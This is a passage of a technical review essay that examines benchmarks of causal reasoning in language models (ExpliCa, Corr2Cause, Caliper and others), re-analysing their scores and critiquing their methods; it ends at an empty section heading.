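*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), whose models included GPT-4o (2024), extends the test to whole stories. The researchers generated a causal graph of events, then had a language model write the story either from causes to effects or in reverse. The models relied on the order of narration to judge what caused what. They could avoid this shortcut by extracting a causal graph from the story and answering from the graph alone. The researchers suggest that the models return to the shortcut when they see the story again. If so, the models could recover the causal relations from a story told in reverse but didn't always use them.

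The effect of order also depends on how clearly a text marks its causes. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that putting the effect before the cause significantly lowered some language models' scores, especially when the text had no explicit causal word. In the formula above, an explicit "because" increases $s$, so order has less influence on the answer.

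In some English sentences, the order of the parts does not show which one is the cause. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* compares "so big that he fell", where size caused the fall, with "so happy that he went", where going caused the happiness. The two have the same structure, so a model that always takes the first part as the cause will misread the second example.

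### Choosing "so", "because", "then" or "after"

In the climate study, a model could answer yes too readily. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having models choose the word that best joins two sentences. The best word between "Martina has been vaccinated" and "Martina has less chance of getting the flu" is "so". With the sentences swapped, it is "because". The causal relation is the same in both orders, so a model that understands it should do equally well in both.

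ExpliCa has 600 sentence pairs. In about a third the events are causally related, in another third they are related only in time, and in the rest they are unrelated. The researchers joined every pair in both orders with "so", "because", "then" and "after", making 4,800 items. They left out causal verbs, whose differences in meaning can change a question, and replaced pronouns with nouns. They also checked that the words in related pairs were no more strongly associated than those in unrelated pairs.

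Fifteen native English speakers rated how well the connecting word fitted each item, from 1 to 10. The word with the highest average became the correct answer, and if every word rated poorly, the pair counted as unrelated. The raters may have disagreed, and the study doesn't report how often one person's favourite word matched the average, so we can't conclude from a model's score of 70% that it did worse than a typical person.

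The answer key also marks a model wrong for choosing a word that people rated almost as highly as the correct one. A worked example in the models' prompts gives "then" as the answer for "James took the phone" and "James called Clara", but "so" could also fit, because he may have taken the phone to call her.

Miliani and colleagues tested seven models. In the rating task, where models scored the joined sentences as people had done, results were best when the cause came first and "so" was the right word. GPT-4o (2024) shows a different pattern in the other two tasks, where it filled a gap or picked a lettered option. The figures are the share of items on which it chose the right word.

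| Task for GPT-4o | "So" | "Because" | "Then" | "After" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, no examples | 78% | 72% | 72% | 52% |
| Rating, with examples | 83% | 74% | 80% | 75% |
| Fill the gap, no examples | 16% | 83% | 49% | 76% |
| Fill the gap, with examples | 44% | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| Lettered options, no examples | 42% | 72% | 62% | 36% |
| Lettered options, with examples | 47% | 77% | 68% | 33% |

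The format of the task affected GPT-4o's performance more than the order of the events. GPT-4o did better on "so" than on "because" only when rating sentences, whereas a general advantage for causes that come first would have appeared in every task. The gap-filling prompt may have contributed to the reversal in that task, since it offered "thus" as an option while its worked example used "so". But the lettered options did include "so", and GPT-4o still scored 30 points lower on it than on "because".

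GPT-4o's mistakes fit this reading. In most of them, it got the order right but confused time with cause, for instance by treating an "after" pair as a "because" pair. The smaller models more often got both the type of relation and the order wrong. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.46 when it wrote freely and at 0.77 when a program limited it to valid answers, so some of the apparent difference from people came from how it formatted its replies.

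A model's preference for one word can look like an effect of order. When Falcon-7B (2023) rated sentences without being given examples, it got 88% of the "after" items right and no more than 5% of the items for any other word. It favoured "after" almost regardless of the sentences, so it was very consistent but only 19% accurate.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability, and counted the connecting word that gave the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Falcon scored 66% by this method, the best of the five open models. The five models averaged 89% on "so" and 70% on "because". This gap may reflect an advantage for causes that come first, but a general preference for "so" would also raise the "so" score, because a model that always chose "so" would get every "so" item right.

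ExpliCa offers some evidence that the models weren't just repeating familiar phrases. Miliani and colleagues counted how often the two main verbs and the connecting word of each item occurred together in a large collection of web text. In the rating task without examples, GPT-4o scored 69% on the rarest combinations and 70% on the most frequent. GPT-4o-mini (2024) rose slightly, from 62% to 67%, but the five open models did not improve steadily with frequency. These results don't rule out recitation of common causal facts, because the web collection is not the models' actual training text and familiar events can be described with other verbs.

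Bondielli, Miliani and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Struggle on Explicit Causality in Italian*, repeated part of the test with 20 models, including GPT-4.1 (2025). No model reached 70%, and the paper reports that GPT models scored about 20 points lower than in English. Bondielli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models still rely on the statistics of text. The answer key may also explain the low scores, because it carries over the English speakers' ratings and gives a "correct" connecting word for all 1,200 items, including 400 whose sentences the researchers had written to be unrelated. If those 400 count towards the scores, as the description suggests, many of the lost points are weak evidence of poor causal understanding. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) did much better when it could reason before answering, which the key is less likely to explain.

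### Sentences from the training text and their paraphrases

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* tested memorised wording more directly. It used 1,434 sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Six of its seven models had been trained on the Pile: three Pythia models and two Dolly models (all 2023), and GPT-J (2021). The exception was Qwen-7B (2023). GPT-4o-mini (2024) wrote five paraphrases of each sentence, and did the same for newer sentences published after the models' training data ended.

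In one task the models sorted each sentence into one of four types: a direct causal claim, a hedged or conditional one, a correlation, or no relationship. Accuracy ranged from 17.5% for GPT-J to 32.8% for Qwen, with 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on original and paraphrased sentences differed by at most 1.3 points, but this isn't good evidence that the models can handle paraphrase, because their accuracy was close to chance on both. All seven did worse than a program that always answered "no relationship", which would have scored about 42% on the older sentences.

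In a second task, models were asked a question about a sentence and chose from options that included the original wording and paraphrases. The models trained on the Pile chose the original 24.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 24.2% to 25.4%). *Causal Understanding by LLMs* compares this with 25% and concludes that the models had no preference for text they had seen.

The comparison with 25% assumes blind guessing among four options. In one published example, the options are the original sentence, two paraphrases and "I don't know". A model that understood the sentence but didn't remember its wording would reject "I don't know" and choose the original about a third of the time. A rate of 24.8% looks more like guessing, as does the near-even spread of probability across the options. A model that guesses may remember the wording but fail to use that memory.

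The study also notes that earlier research suggests models reliably memorise a text only if it appears in their training data a hundred times or more, and a sentence from one abstract may have appeared only once. The 24.8% is good evidence that being in the training text gave these sentences no measurable advantage in this task, but it is not evidence about often repeated causal claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

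The study's conclusion that the models lack a structured representation of causes is stronger than a failed multiple-choice test can support. In ExpliCa, for example, Falcon scored 0% when given lettered options and no examples, but it gave the highest probability to the sentence with the right connecting word 66% of the time. Pythia and GPT-J, which were not trained to follow instructions, could have had the same trouble with the format.

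### Ambiguous questions or stable mistakes

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* also reports that, depending on the model, between 60% and 75% of questions got the same wrong answer across paraphrases, defined as consistency above 0.7 and accuracy below 0.3. The paper calls these questions inherently ambiguous. The idea is that if every rewording leads to the same mistake, the question may be at fault.

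A consistent mistake can just as easily come from the model. A model that labelled every sentence "correlational" would be perfectly consistent and would be wrong on 66% of the older sentences, which is within the reported range. One that always answered "direct causal" would be wrong on 84%. Neither error rate would be evidence of whether the sentences were ambiguous.

The study's other results also count against ambiguity. The researchers trained a small BERT classifier on the human labels so that it could label the newer sentences, and it reached an F1 of 0.97. If most questions had no clear answer, no classifier could predict the labels so well. The classifier could have learned conventions that the sentences don't make obvious, such as that "may" marks a conditional claim. The categories might then confuse a reader without instructions, but each sentence would still have a settled label.

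The errors often occurred in sentences that had several clauses or hedges such as "may influence", which the researchers see as signs of ambiguity. But a hedge defines the conditional category, so a model that ignores "may" will make the same mistake in every faithful paraphrase, as we would expect from a stable misunderstanding.

Before accepting that the models were stably wrong, though, one has to know what "consistency" measured, and the study doesn't define the score exactly. Suppose a model guesses independently on six wordings of a question, with a 25% chance of being right each time. Its accuracy will be below 0.3 if it gets none or one right, which happens with probability

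$$0.75^6 + 6(0.25)(0.75^5) \approx 0.53$$

So guessing alone puts about 53% of questions below the accuracy limit. Whether they also pass the consistency limit depends on the definition:

- If consistency is the share of wordings that get the same answer, at least five of the six must agree. Random guesses agree on the same wrong answer that often for only about 1% of questions, so 60–75% would be strong evidence of stable mistakes.
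- If consistency compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, nearly flat probabilities look alike every time. A guessing model would then pass easily, and most of the "ambiguous" questions could be a product of chance.

The second definition fits the older models better. The correlation between the probabilities for different wordings was close to zero for Pythia and below 0.2 for GPT-J and Dolly. The study says elsewhere that models treat sentences with the same meaning as unrelated inputs, but this is hard to reconcile with the models giving the same wrong answer most of the time.

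Qwen-7B is the exception, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.78. It usually put more than 95% of the probability on one answer, but only a third of its answers were right, so it was probably consistently wrong on many questions. Guessing is the more likely explanation for the other six models, and ambiguity remains unproven as an explanation for all seven.

Several people could label the disputed sentences independently. A sentence is ambiguous if they split between two labels, and the model is wrong if they agree but it keeps giving another answer. Further tests could show whether different models make the same mistake on the same sentences, and whether each mistake persists when the options are reordered.

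Until then, a high consistency score, including a high $P_C$, doesn't show that a model is accurate. A tester can separate consistency from accuracy by reporting three shares of the questions: those the model gets right in every wording, those it gets wrong with the same answer in every wording, and those on which its answers vary. Because Falcon tends to choose "after", most of its ExpliCa items would fall in the second group, where rewording wouldn't reveal the errors.

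## Corr2Cause: fine-tuned models on reworded hypotheses

A model trained on text about rain and floods may answer questions about them from memory, however the questions are worded. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, avoided this problem by replacing events with letters such as A, B and C. Their data set, Corr2Cause, has 207,972 questions. Each has a premise, which lists the variables that correlate and those that are independent, and a hypothesis, which makes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim follows from the premise.

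Every hypothesis comes from one of six sentence templates, so the researchers could reword the whole test by rewriting those templates. They fine-tuned 17 models on the original wording. The best reached an F1 of 94.7 out of 100 on that wording and 55.5 on the reworded hypotheses.

### When correlations settle a cause

One of the simplest questions has three variables:

- **Premise:** A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B.
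- **Hypothesis:** A directly causes C.

The claim is valid. Each premise describes a closed system, with no hidden variables. The only causal graph that then fits these correlations has arrows from A to C and from B to C, because an arrow from C to either A or B would make A and B correlate too.

If the premise says only that A correlates with B, two graphs fit, one with an arrow from A to B and one with an arrow from B to A. "A directly causes B" is then invalid, which means that it doesn't follow, not that it is false. In general, for a premise $s$ and a hypothesis $h$:

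$$h \text{ is valid} \iff h \text{ is true in every causal graph that fits } s$$

A claim can be valid even when several graphs fit the correlations. Suppose the three-variable question also included D and E, which correlate with each other and with nothing else. The arrow between D and E could point either way, but A would still cause C in both graphs. The introduction to the Corr2Cause paper states a stricter rule, that the correlations must match a single causal structure, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats it. But the researchers describe labeling a claim valid if it holds in every graph that fits.

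Only three of the 90 questions about three variables have valid claims. These claims, which all share the premise above, are that A directly causes C, that B directly causes C, and that A and B have a common effect. In the whole data set, which goes up to six variables, only 18.6% of claims are valid, so Jin and colleagues use F1 as their main score.

Rewording a question can easily drop the closed system. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 (2023) turn some of the questions into everyday stories. Its version of the three-variable question is about junk food, television and obesity, but leaves out the closed system, so an unmentioned factor such as low income could explain why junk food and obesity correlate. "Eating junk food directly affects obesity" no longer follows, but the story still presents it as valid. In another story, GPT-4 kept the closed system of two variables, ice cream sales and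 swimming pool attendance, but explained their correlation by hot weather, a third variable that the premise rules out.

### The templates and their replacements

The main rewording test changed only the hypothesis. The table gives each original template, its replacement, and the share of such claims that are valid in the experiments' test set. The shares follow from the scores Jin and colleagues published for each kind of claim.

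| Claim | Original | Reworded | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A directly causes B. | A directly affects B. | 16% |
| Indirect cause, "something else" version | A causes something else which causes B. | A influences B through some mediator(s). | 9% |
| Indirect cause, "not direct" version | A is a cause for B, but not a direct one. | A influences B through some mediator(s). | 7% |
| Common effect | There exists at least one collider (i.e., common effect) of A and B. | A and B together cause some other variable(s). | 32% |
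| Common cause | There exists at least one confounder (i.e., common cause) of A and B. | Some variable(s) cause(s) both A and B. | 10% |

Five rows cover six templates because "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" both became "A directly causes B".

Jin and colleagues chose their tests after searching the data for phrases that tend to occur with one label. The ten strongest were all associated with "invalid", and all came from the two templates about indirect causes. Some, such as "a cause for" and "a direct one", are part of the templates' wording, and rewording removes them. Others, such as "for D but" and "for E but", include a variable's name, so a second test renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet. A became Z, B became Y and so on.

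The researchers measured these links with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a phrase and a label occur together than chance would predict. They report a value of 1.69 for "a cause" and "invalid", which is hard to explain because more than 80% of all claims are invalid. At that share, no phrase can occur with "invalid" more than 1.23 times as often as chance predicts, which limits the value to about 0.3 in base 2. The ranking is more believable than the values, because the two templates about indirect causes have the lowest shares of valid claims.

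A model could get an F1 of 33.8 from the templates alone, without reading the premise, by answering "valid" to every claim about a common effect and "invalid" to everything else. The best of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, BART MNLI (2019), had an F1 of 33.4. Its recall was 35.4%, the same as this rule's, and its precision was 31.6%, compared with the rule's 32.4%. The paper doesn't break down BART MNLI's score by kind of claim, so the model may have reached it in another way, but the score is no evidence that it used the correlations in the premise.

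### Are the replacements equivalent?

"Directly causes" and "directly affects" are interchangeable here because an arrow in these graphs stands for any direct effect, including a preventive one. The two sentences about a common cause are also close in meaning. Both leave it unclear whether a variable that causes A directly and B indirectly is a common cause, although under the labels only a direct cause of both qualifies.

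The new sentence about a common effect, "A and B together cause", could mean that neither has any effect without the other, while the original means only that both affect the same variable. Most readers would probably understand it as intended, since the premise contains no information about combined effects.

"A influences B through some mediator(s)" is not equivalent to the hypothesis it replaces, "A is a cause for B, but not a direct one." The original rules out a direct effect, while the replacement allows one alongside the indirect route. The two differ on a test question discussed in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026). The question's premise fits only one graph, in which A causes D both directly and through C. In this graph, "A is a cause for D, but not a direct one" is false, but "A influences D through some mediator(s)"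 is true. The answer key has "invalid" for both, if the labels follow the paper's definition of this relation, which excludes direct causes.

The "something else" version has the same problem even before rewording. "A causes something else which causes D" is true in that graph but invalid under the definition. A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore lose some marks on the original test and more on the reworded one. Jin and colleagues don't report how many questions have both a direct and an indirect route.

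### Scores after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning the models, the researchers changed only the test questions. The table shows F1 for four of the 17 models. Models marked "MNLI" had already learned from a different data set to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI (2019) | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| LLaMA2-7B (2023) | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
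| GPT2-Large (2019) | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |

The paper's text gives the largest drop after rewording as 39.29 points, for RoBERTa-Large MNLI, but its results show a larger drop of 40.68 points for LLaMA2-7B.

Despite these steep drops, the models still did far better than the simplest strategies. All 17 had F1 scores between 52 and 67 on the reworded questions, compared with about 26 for answering "valid" every time and about 34 for the common-effect rule. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) describes conventional models as often "near-random" on the altered questions. That description fits GPT2-Large after renaming, but it does not fit any of the models after rewording.

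The high original scores also can't come from the templates alone, because no rule based only on them scores above 34. If causes always come earlier in the alphabet than their effects, a rule could also accept every claim that an earlier letter directly causes a later one. That rule would reach about 45, but even BERT-Base scored 69. The models had almost certainly learned something about which correlations go with which claims. Much of what they learned was tied to the exact wording, perhaps because a model had learned a separate procedure for each template and couldn't match reworded sentences to the right one. The whole data set uses only 65 distinct tokens, and the original templates never use "influences" or "mediator". Failing to connect a new sentence with a known relation is a weakness, but a narrower one than being unable to work out causes from correlations.

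Models that scored highest on the original questions often lost the most when the questions were reworded. This is partly because a high score has more room to fall, but the six models with original scores above 91 also averaged lower on the reworded questions than the other eleven did (56.3 versus 63.5). BERT-Base scored 25 points below RoBERTa-Large MNLI on the original questions but nearly 6 points above it on the reworded ones.

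The pattern reversed after renaming. The same six models averaged 51.7 and the other eleven 43.6, so the top scorers were not simply more fragile. They may have fitted the six sentences more closely than the others, while learning rules that carried over somewhat better to new letters. The groups contain different kinds of model, so their averages are only a rough guide.

### Which answers changed

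For the renamed questions, Jin and colleagues give enough detail about RoBERTa-Large MNLI to recover how many valid claims it found:

| Claim | Valid claims in the test | Found, original names | Found, new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 123 | 119 | 86 |
| Indirect cause, "something else" version | 33 | 31 | 10 |
| Indirect cause, "not direct" version | 28 | 28 | 5 |
| Common effect | 121 | 118 | 81 |
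| Common cause | 37 | 37 | 25 |
| **Total** | **342** | **333** | **207** |

The model accepted 61 invalid claims, up from 28, but its main problem was that it missed valid ones. Its accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 91.3%, because most claims are invalid and it still rejected nearly all of those. On the "not direct" claims, it found 5 of the 28 valid ones and scored 93.6%, while always answering "invalid" would have scored 92.5%.

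The way the researchers built the graphs may explain part of the effect of renaming. They allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow the same order, as they do in the two graphs described above, a claim that a later letter causes an earlier one is never valid. A model could learn this pattern, and reversing the alphabet would make it reject valid claims. But claims about a common effect have no direction, and RoBERTa-Large MNLI lost 37 of the 118 it had found. The new letters must also have interfered in some other way, perhaps because the model had never seen them used as variables.

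For the reworded questions, the paper reports only F1, and RoBERTa-Large MNLI's score of 55.45 could reflect two very different results. If the model still accepted only 28 invalid claims, it accepted about 142 of the 342 valid ones. If it still accepted 333 valid claims, it also accepted about 526 invalid ones. The first result would mean that it rarely accepted claims in unfamiliar words. The second would suggest that it had relied on phrases such as "a direct one" to reject claims and accepted too many when those phrases were missing. In either case, at least about 190 of its 2,246 answers changed.

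Many of those 2,246 questions were duplicates. The first version of the data set included "A directly causes B" twice, once as a claim about A's children and once as a claim about B's parents. It also included each claim about a common cause or effect twice, with A and B in either order. Removing the duplicates later reduced the test set to 1,162 questions. Drops of 40 points are too large for the duplicates to matter, but small differences between models are less certain than they would be with 2,246 distinct questions.

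### Why the drops say little about other models

Fine-tuning on a few fixed templates encourages the weakness that the rewording test detects. During training, a rule tied to the words "but not a direct one" works just as well as a rule tied to their meaning, because the data never express the claim in any other way. A general chatbot is trained on many kinds of text that use "causes", "affects" and "influences", and if that training didn't include Corr2Cause, nothing in it rewarded learning the six template sentences. The chatbot may still handle rewording badly, but the fine-tuned models' results can't show that.

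Jin and colleagues similarly recommend the altered questions for testing fine-tuned models and consider the original questions safe for models that have not seen the data. But Corr2Cause and its altered versions have been public since 2023, so a recent model may have been trained on any of them. New templates would now make a better test, including for models trained to reason about causes. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 (2025) to rephrase the whole problem for such models, not just one sentence.

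A drop in score is also hard to interpret when a model does badly on the original questions. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 (2023) had an F1 of 29.1 on them. The published scores show that it accepted none of the 750 claims about direct causes, although 123 were valid. It accepted 321 of the 373 claims about a common cause, although only 37 were valid, and 328 of the 373 about a common effect. Its answers depended mainly on the kind of claim and very little on the correlations. If it had still recognised the kinds of claim after rewording, it could have given the same answers and appeared perfectly robust.

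### Newer models without fine-tuning

Later models have done much better on the original questions. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) asked Qwen3-32B for a plain yes or no, as Jin and colleagues had asked GPT-4. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar instead named the main steps of the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the causal graphs that fit a set of correlations, and told their models to follow it. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues gave more detailed instructions for the same procedure.

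| Model | Instructions | F1, original questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Yes or no only | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | Yes or no only | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (2025) | Steps named | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Steps named | 64.6 |
| o3-mini (2025) | Steps named | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Detailed steps | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | Detailed steps | 77.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | Detailed steps | 85.4 |
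| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Detailed steps | 85.4 |

The instructions changed along with the models, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. Size seems to matter too, since Qwen3.5-9B scored 38 points below Qwen3.5-27B with the same instructions. None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the best scores here are not an upper limit for current models.

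Only Qwen3.5-27B has published scores on the altered questions. In single runs, its F1 was 73.0 on the original questions, 75.4 on the reworded ones and 72.3 on the renamed ones. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Three further runs on the original questions scored 74.6, 81.0 and 76.9 (the 77.5 in the table is their average). The scores show no sign of the collapse that Jin and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. Qwen3.5-27B scored well below most of the fine-tuned models on the original questions, but higher than all 17 of them on both altered sets.

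If the faulty replacement for "but not a direct one" had made many of the answers in the key wrong, a model that followed the new wording should have scored lower too. Qwen3.5-27B did not, so the faulty key probably explains little of the 40-point drops. However, Qwen3.5-27B makes too many mistakes of its own for this result to rule out a smaller effect.

The original test in this comparison had 1,162 questions and the altered tests had 2,246 each, so the scores don't form matched pairs and can't be used to calculate a flip rate. Some answers would have changed even without rewording. Over the three further runs, Qwen3.5-27B changed its answer at least once on 111 of the 1,162 original questions (9.6%).

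Most of its remaining errors seem to come from the difficulty of the reasoning. In the question about the five-variable graph, the model had to decide whether A and C have a common effect. It wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly ruled out the arrow from A to D, and answered no. All 111 unstable questions had at least five variables.

In a small pilot of 300 seven-variable claims, half of them valid, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of only 28.4 and found 18% of the valid claims. Adding a variable therefore seems to have lowered F1 far more than rewording did. However, the seven-variable questions were new, while the model could have seen the public ones in training. Longer reasoning may also have reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens for each question and answer.

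Two other studies make weaker claims about robustness. *Structured Thinking Matters* reports that its method of having a model draw a graph first holds up under rewording and renaming, but gives no scores for either. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) reworded its instructions and worked examples but left the test questions unchanged. This tests whether a model can apply examples phrased differently from the question, but not whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

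## Caliper: replacing the names of the variables

In Caliper (June 2026), Yu and Zhou replaced meaningful variable names with meaningless ones, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2. They wanted to know whether language models use the relations stated in a question or rely on associations with words such as "smoking". The renaming in Corr2Cause only swapped one set of letters for another, so those questions lost no meaning.

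Caliper replaces content words with placeholders such as X1 and X2 and keeps the question's form, including its numbers and connecting words, whereas a paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the content. The right answer should stay the same only if the question contains everything needed to answer it. "Smoking makes cancer more likely. Does smoking affect the risk of cancer?" can still be answered after the replacement, but "Does smoking cause cancer?" can't, because the answer depends on knowing what X1 and X2 stand for.

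### Three sets of questions

Yu and Zhou used three data sets, which differ in how much everyday knowledge their questions require.

CLadder (2023) contains yes/no questions about probabilities at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes, each question starts from a causal graph whose variables have two possible values. A program computes the answer from the graph and uses a template to turn the problem into English. In one question, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do. The model has to say whether drinking coffee increases the chance of the alarm ringing. The correct answer is yes. Some versions of CLadder use invented words or stories that contradict common sense.

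For the second data set, Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, collected 21,324 questions in the same format as COPA. One of them is:

- **Premise:** Tom holds a copper block by hand and heats it on fire.
- **Question:** What is the effect?
- **Options:** His fingers feel burnt immediately, or the copper block keeps the same.

The writers started from general facts, such as the fact that copper conducts heat well, and thought of a cause and effect that each one could explain. People answered 92% of a sample of 200 questions correctly.

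CRASS has 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if something had been different. An invented example in the same style is "A boy dropped an egg on a stone floor. What would have happened if he had dropped it on a mattress?" The right answer is that the egg would not have broken.

### How the replacement works

CLadder comes with a list of the words that stand for each variable. The Caliper program numbers the variables in the order they appear in the question, then replaces each name, including its plural and other forms, with the variable's placeholder and leaves everything else unchanged. It starts with the longest names, so that it matches "tar deposit" before any shorter name inside it.

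CRASS and e-CARE have no such lists, so the program labels the parts of speech and replaces every noun, including people's names. Each noun gets the same placeholder throughout the question and its options.

A reasoner that uses only the causal structure should give the same answer whether or not the variables are renamed, so Yu and Zhou attribute any drop in accuracy to the loss of familiar words. This follows only if renaming the variables leaves the task unchanged.

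### The drops

The researchers tested five models from 2024 with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also tested nine larger models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-Max, Hermes 3 405B, and DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2. The table gives average accuracy before and after the replacement, with drops in percentage points.

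| Questions | Smaller models: before | After | Drop | Larger models: before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 74.8% | 47.8% | 27.0 | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 68.3% | 57.2% | 11.1 | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.0 |

The CRASS and e-CARE averages for the smaller models leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer to every question in those sets. The last drop differs from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.

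Scores fell in 39 of the 40 comparisons behind these averages; the exception was Hermes 3, which gained 0.8 points on CLadder. Yu and Zhou calculate that chance would produce a result this lopsided about four times in 100 billion. Their calculation treats the 40 results as independent, although the models answered the same questions and several belong to the same family. A fault in the altered questions would lower all the scores together. The consistent drops are good evidence that the altered questions are harder, but they don't explain why.

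DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which reasons at length before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. These drops are smaller than the average drops for the larger models. About a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer, so the small drop on CLadder is especially uncertain.

### Why some questions showed no drop

Yu and Zhou use two comparisons to show that the altered questions are not simply harder to read. The five smaller models' average accuracy rose by 0.4 points on CLadder's observational questions. Their accuracy barely dropped on interventional questions that originally used invented words.

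The trouble with the first comparison is that the models scored only 50.8% on the original observational questions, where guessing scores 50%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of yes/no questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2A - 1$$

An accuracy of 50.8% means $k$ is about 2%. Even if the replacement had removed all of the models' knowledge, accuracy would have fallen by less than a percentage point.

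The same formula narrows the difference between the other two kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Before | After | $k$ before | $k$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 50.8% | 51.2% | 2% | 2% |
| Interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% | 24% | 8% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 12% | 7% |

The interventional drop, in points, is nearly three times the counterfactual drop. As a share of what the models seemed to know to begin with, the drops are closer, at roughly 64% for interventional questions and 43% for counterfactual ones. Yu and Zhou attribute the smaller counterfactual drop to the structure of those questions, but the models also seemed to know less about them to begin with.

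The low observational scores probably have more to do with arithmetic than with causes. In an example from Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, a husband sets the alarm 77% of the time. It rings 76% of the time when he has set it and 26% when he hasn't. To say whether it is more likely to ring than not, the model must calculate

$$0.77 \times 0.76 + 0.23 \times 0.26 \approx 0.65$$

That is hard to do without reasoning step by step, and Yu and Zhou scored the smaller models on the first word of their answer. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 (2026) scored 70.5% on CLadder's questions about correlation without reasoning and 94.2% with it.

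Low scores also weaken the comparison with invented words. Three of the five models scored close to chance on those questions before the replacement. The other two gave the same answer nearly every time, and Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no".

Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B scored between 60% and 65% on interventional questions with familiar names, but only about 50% on questions with invented ones. A fault in Caliper's replacement can't explain this difference, because CLadder's own program wrote the invented words into its questions. The two sets aren't matched pairs, but this is still better evidence that familiar names helped these models than the score drops after Caliper's replacement.

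### How the names helped

Most of the interventional drop came from questions about whether one thing changes the chance of another, like the one about coffee. These made up 222 of the 500 interventional questions, and the smaller models' accuracy on them fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Another 252 questions were about which other variables to take into account when estimating an effect, and the same models' accuracy on those fell from 53.1% to 48.3%. Yu and Zhou think this pattern fits memorisation, because a question about one thing's effect on another resembles familiar claims such as "smoking causes cancer". But Qwen2.5-14B had the reverse pattern, losing 3.1 points on the first type and 13.9 on the second.

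The first type may also need the least causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues found that many of these questions can be solved by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as these percentages and whether certain words appeared. The classifier answered 96.8% of this type correctly, and 86.8% of all CLadder questions.

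Comparing percentages works equally well with or without the names, so a model that always did this would have shown no drop. The smaller models evidently did something else at least some of the time. But a model that fails to compare 42% with 66% because the text looks strange may still understand causes.

One of the printed examples does fit Yu and Zhou's explanation well. Among patients assigned a drug treatment, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. Among the other patients, the figures are 71% and 48%. The question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. The example appears to assume, absurdly, that the assignment affects cholesterol only by changing whether patients have sisters. On that assumption, the effect of having a sister is

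$$\frac{0.76 - 0.71}{0.08 - 0.48} = -0.125$$

so the answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B answered "no" with 98.8% confidence when it saw the names, and "yes" with 54.7% confidence when it saw placeholders. It probably got the original right because a sister is an unlikely cause of low cholesterol, without calculating anything.

Two further analyses are less convincing:

- **Confidence:** On interventional questions, the models' confidence fell two to five times as much where a right answer became wrong as where it stayed right. Yu and Zhou see this as evidence against random disruption. But random disruption would produce a similar pattern, because a confident answer usually has to become much less certain before it changes.
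- **Topics:** The average drop was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 18.5 for stories about penguins, while accuracy rose by 8.8 points for stories about water. Yu and Zhou link the large drops to topics on which models have strong prior beliefs, though penguins are an odd fit. Clarke and colleagues count 37 ordinary stories in CLadder. If the 500 questions were spread evenly over them, each story would have about 14, so 21.3 points would amount to about three questions.

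### Faults in the altered questions

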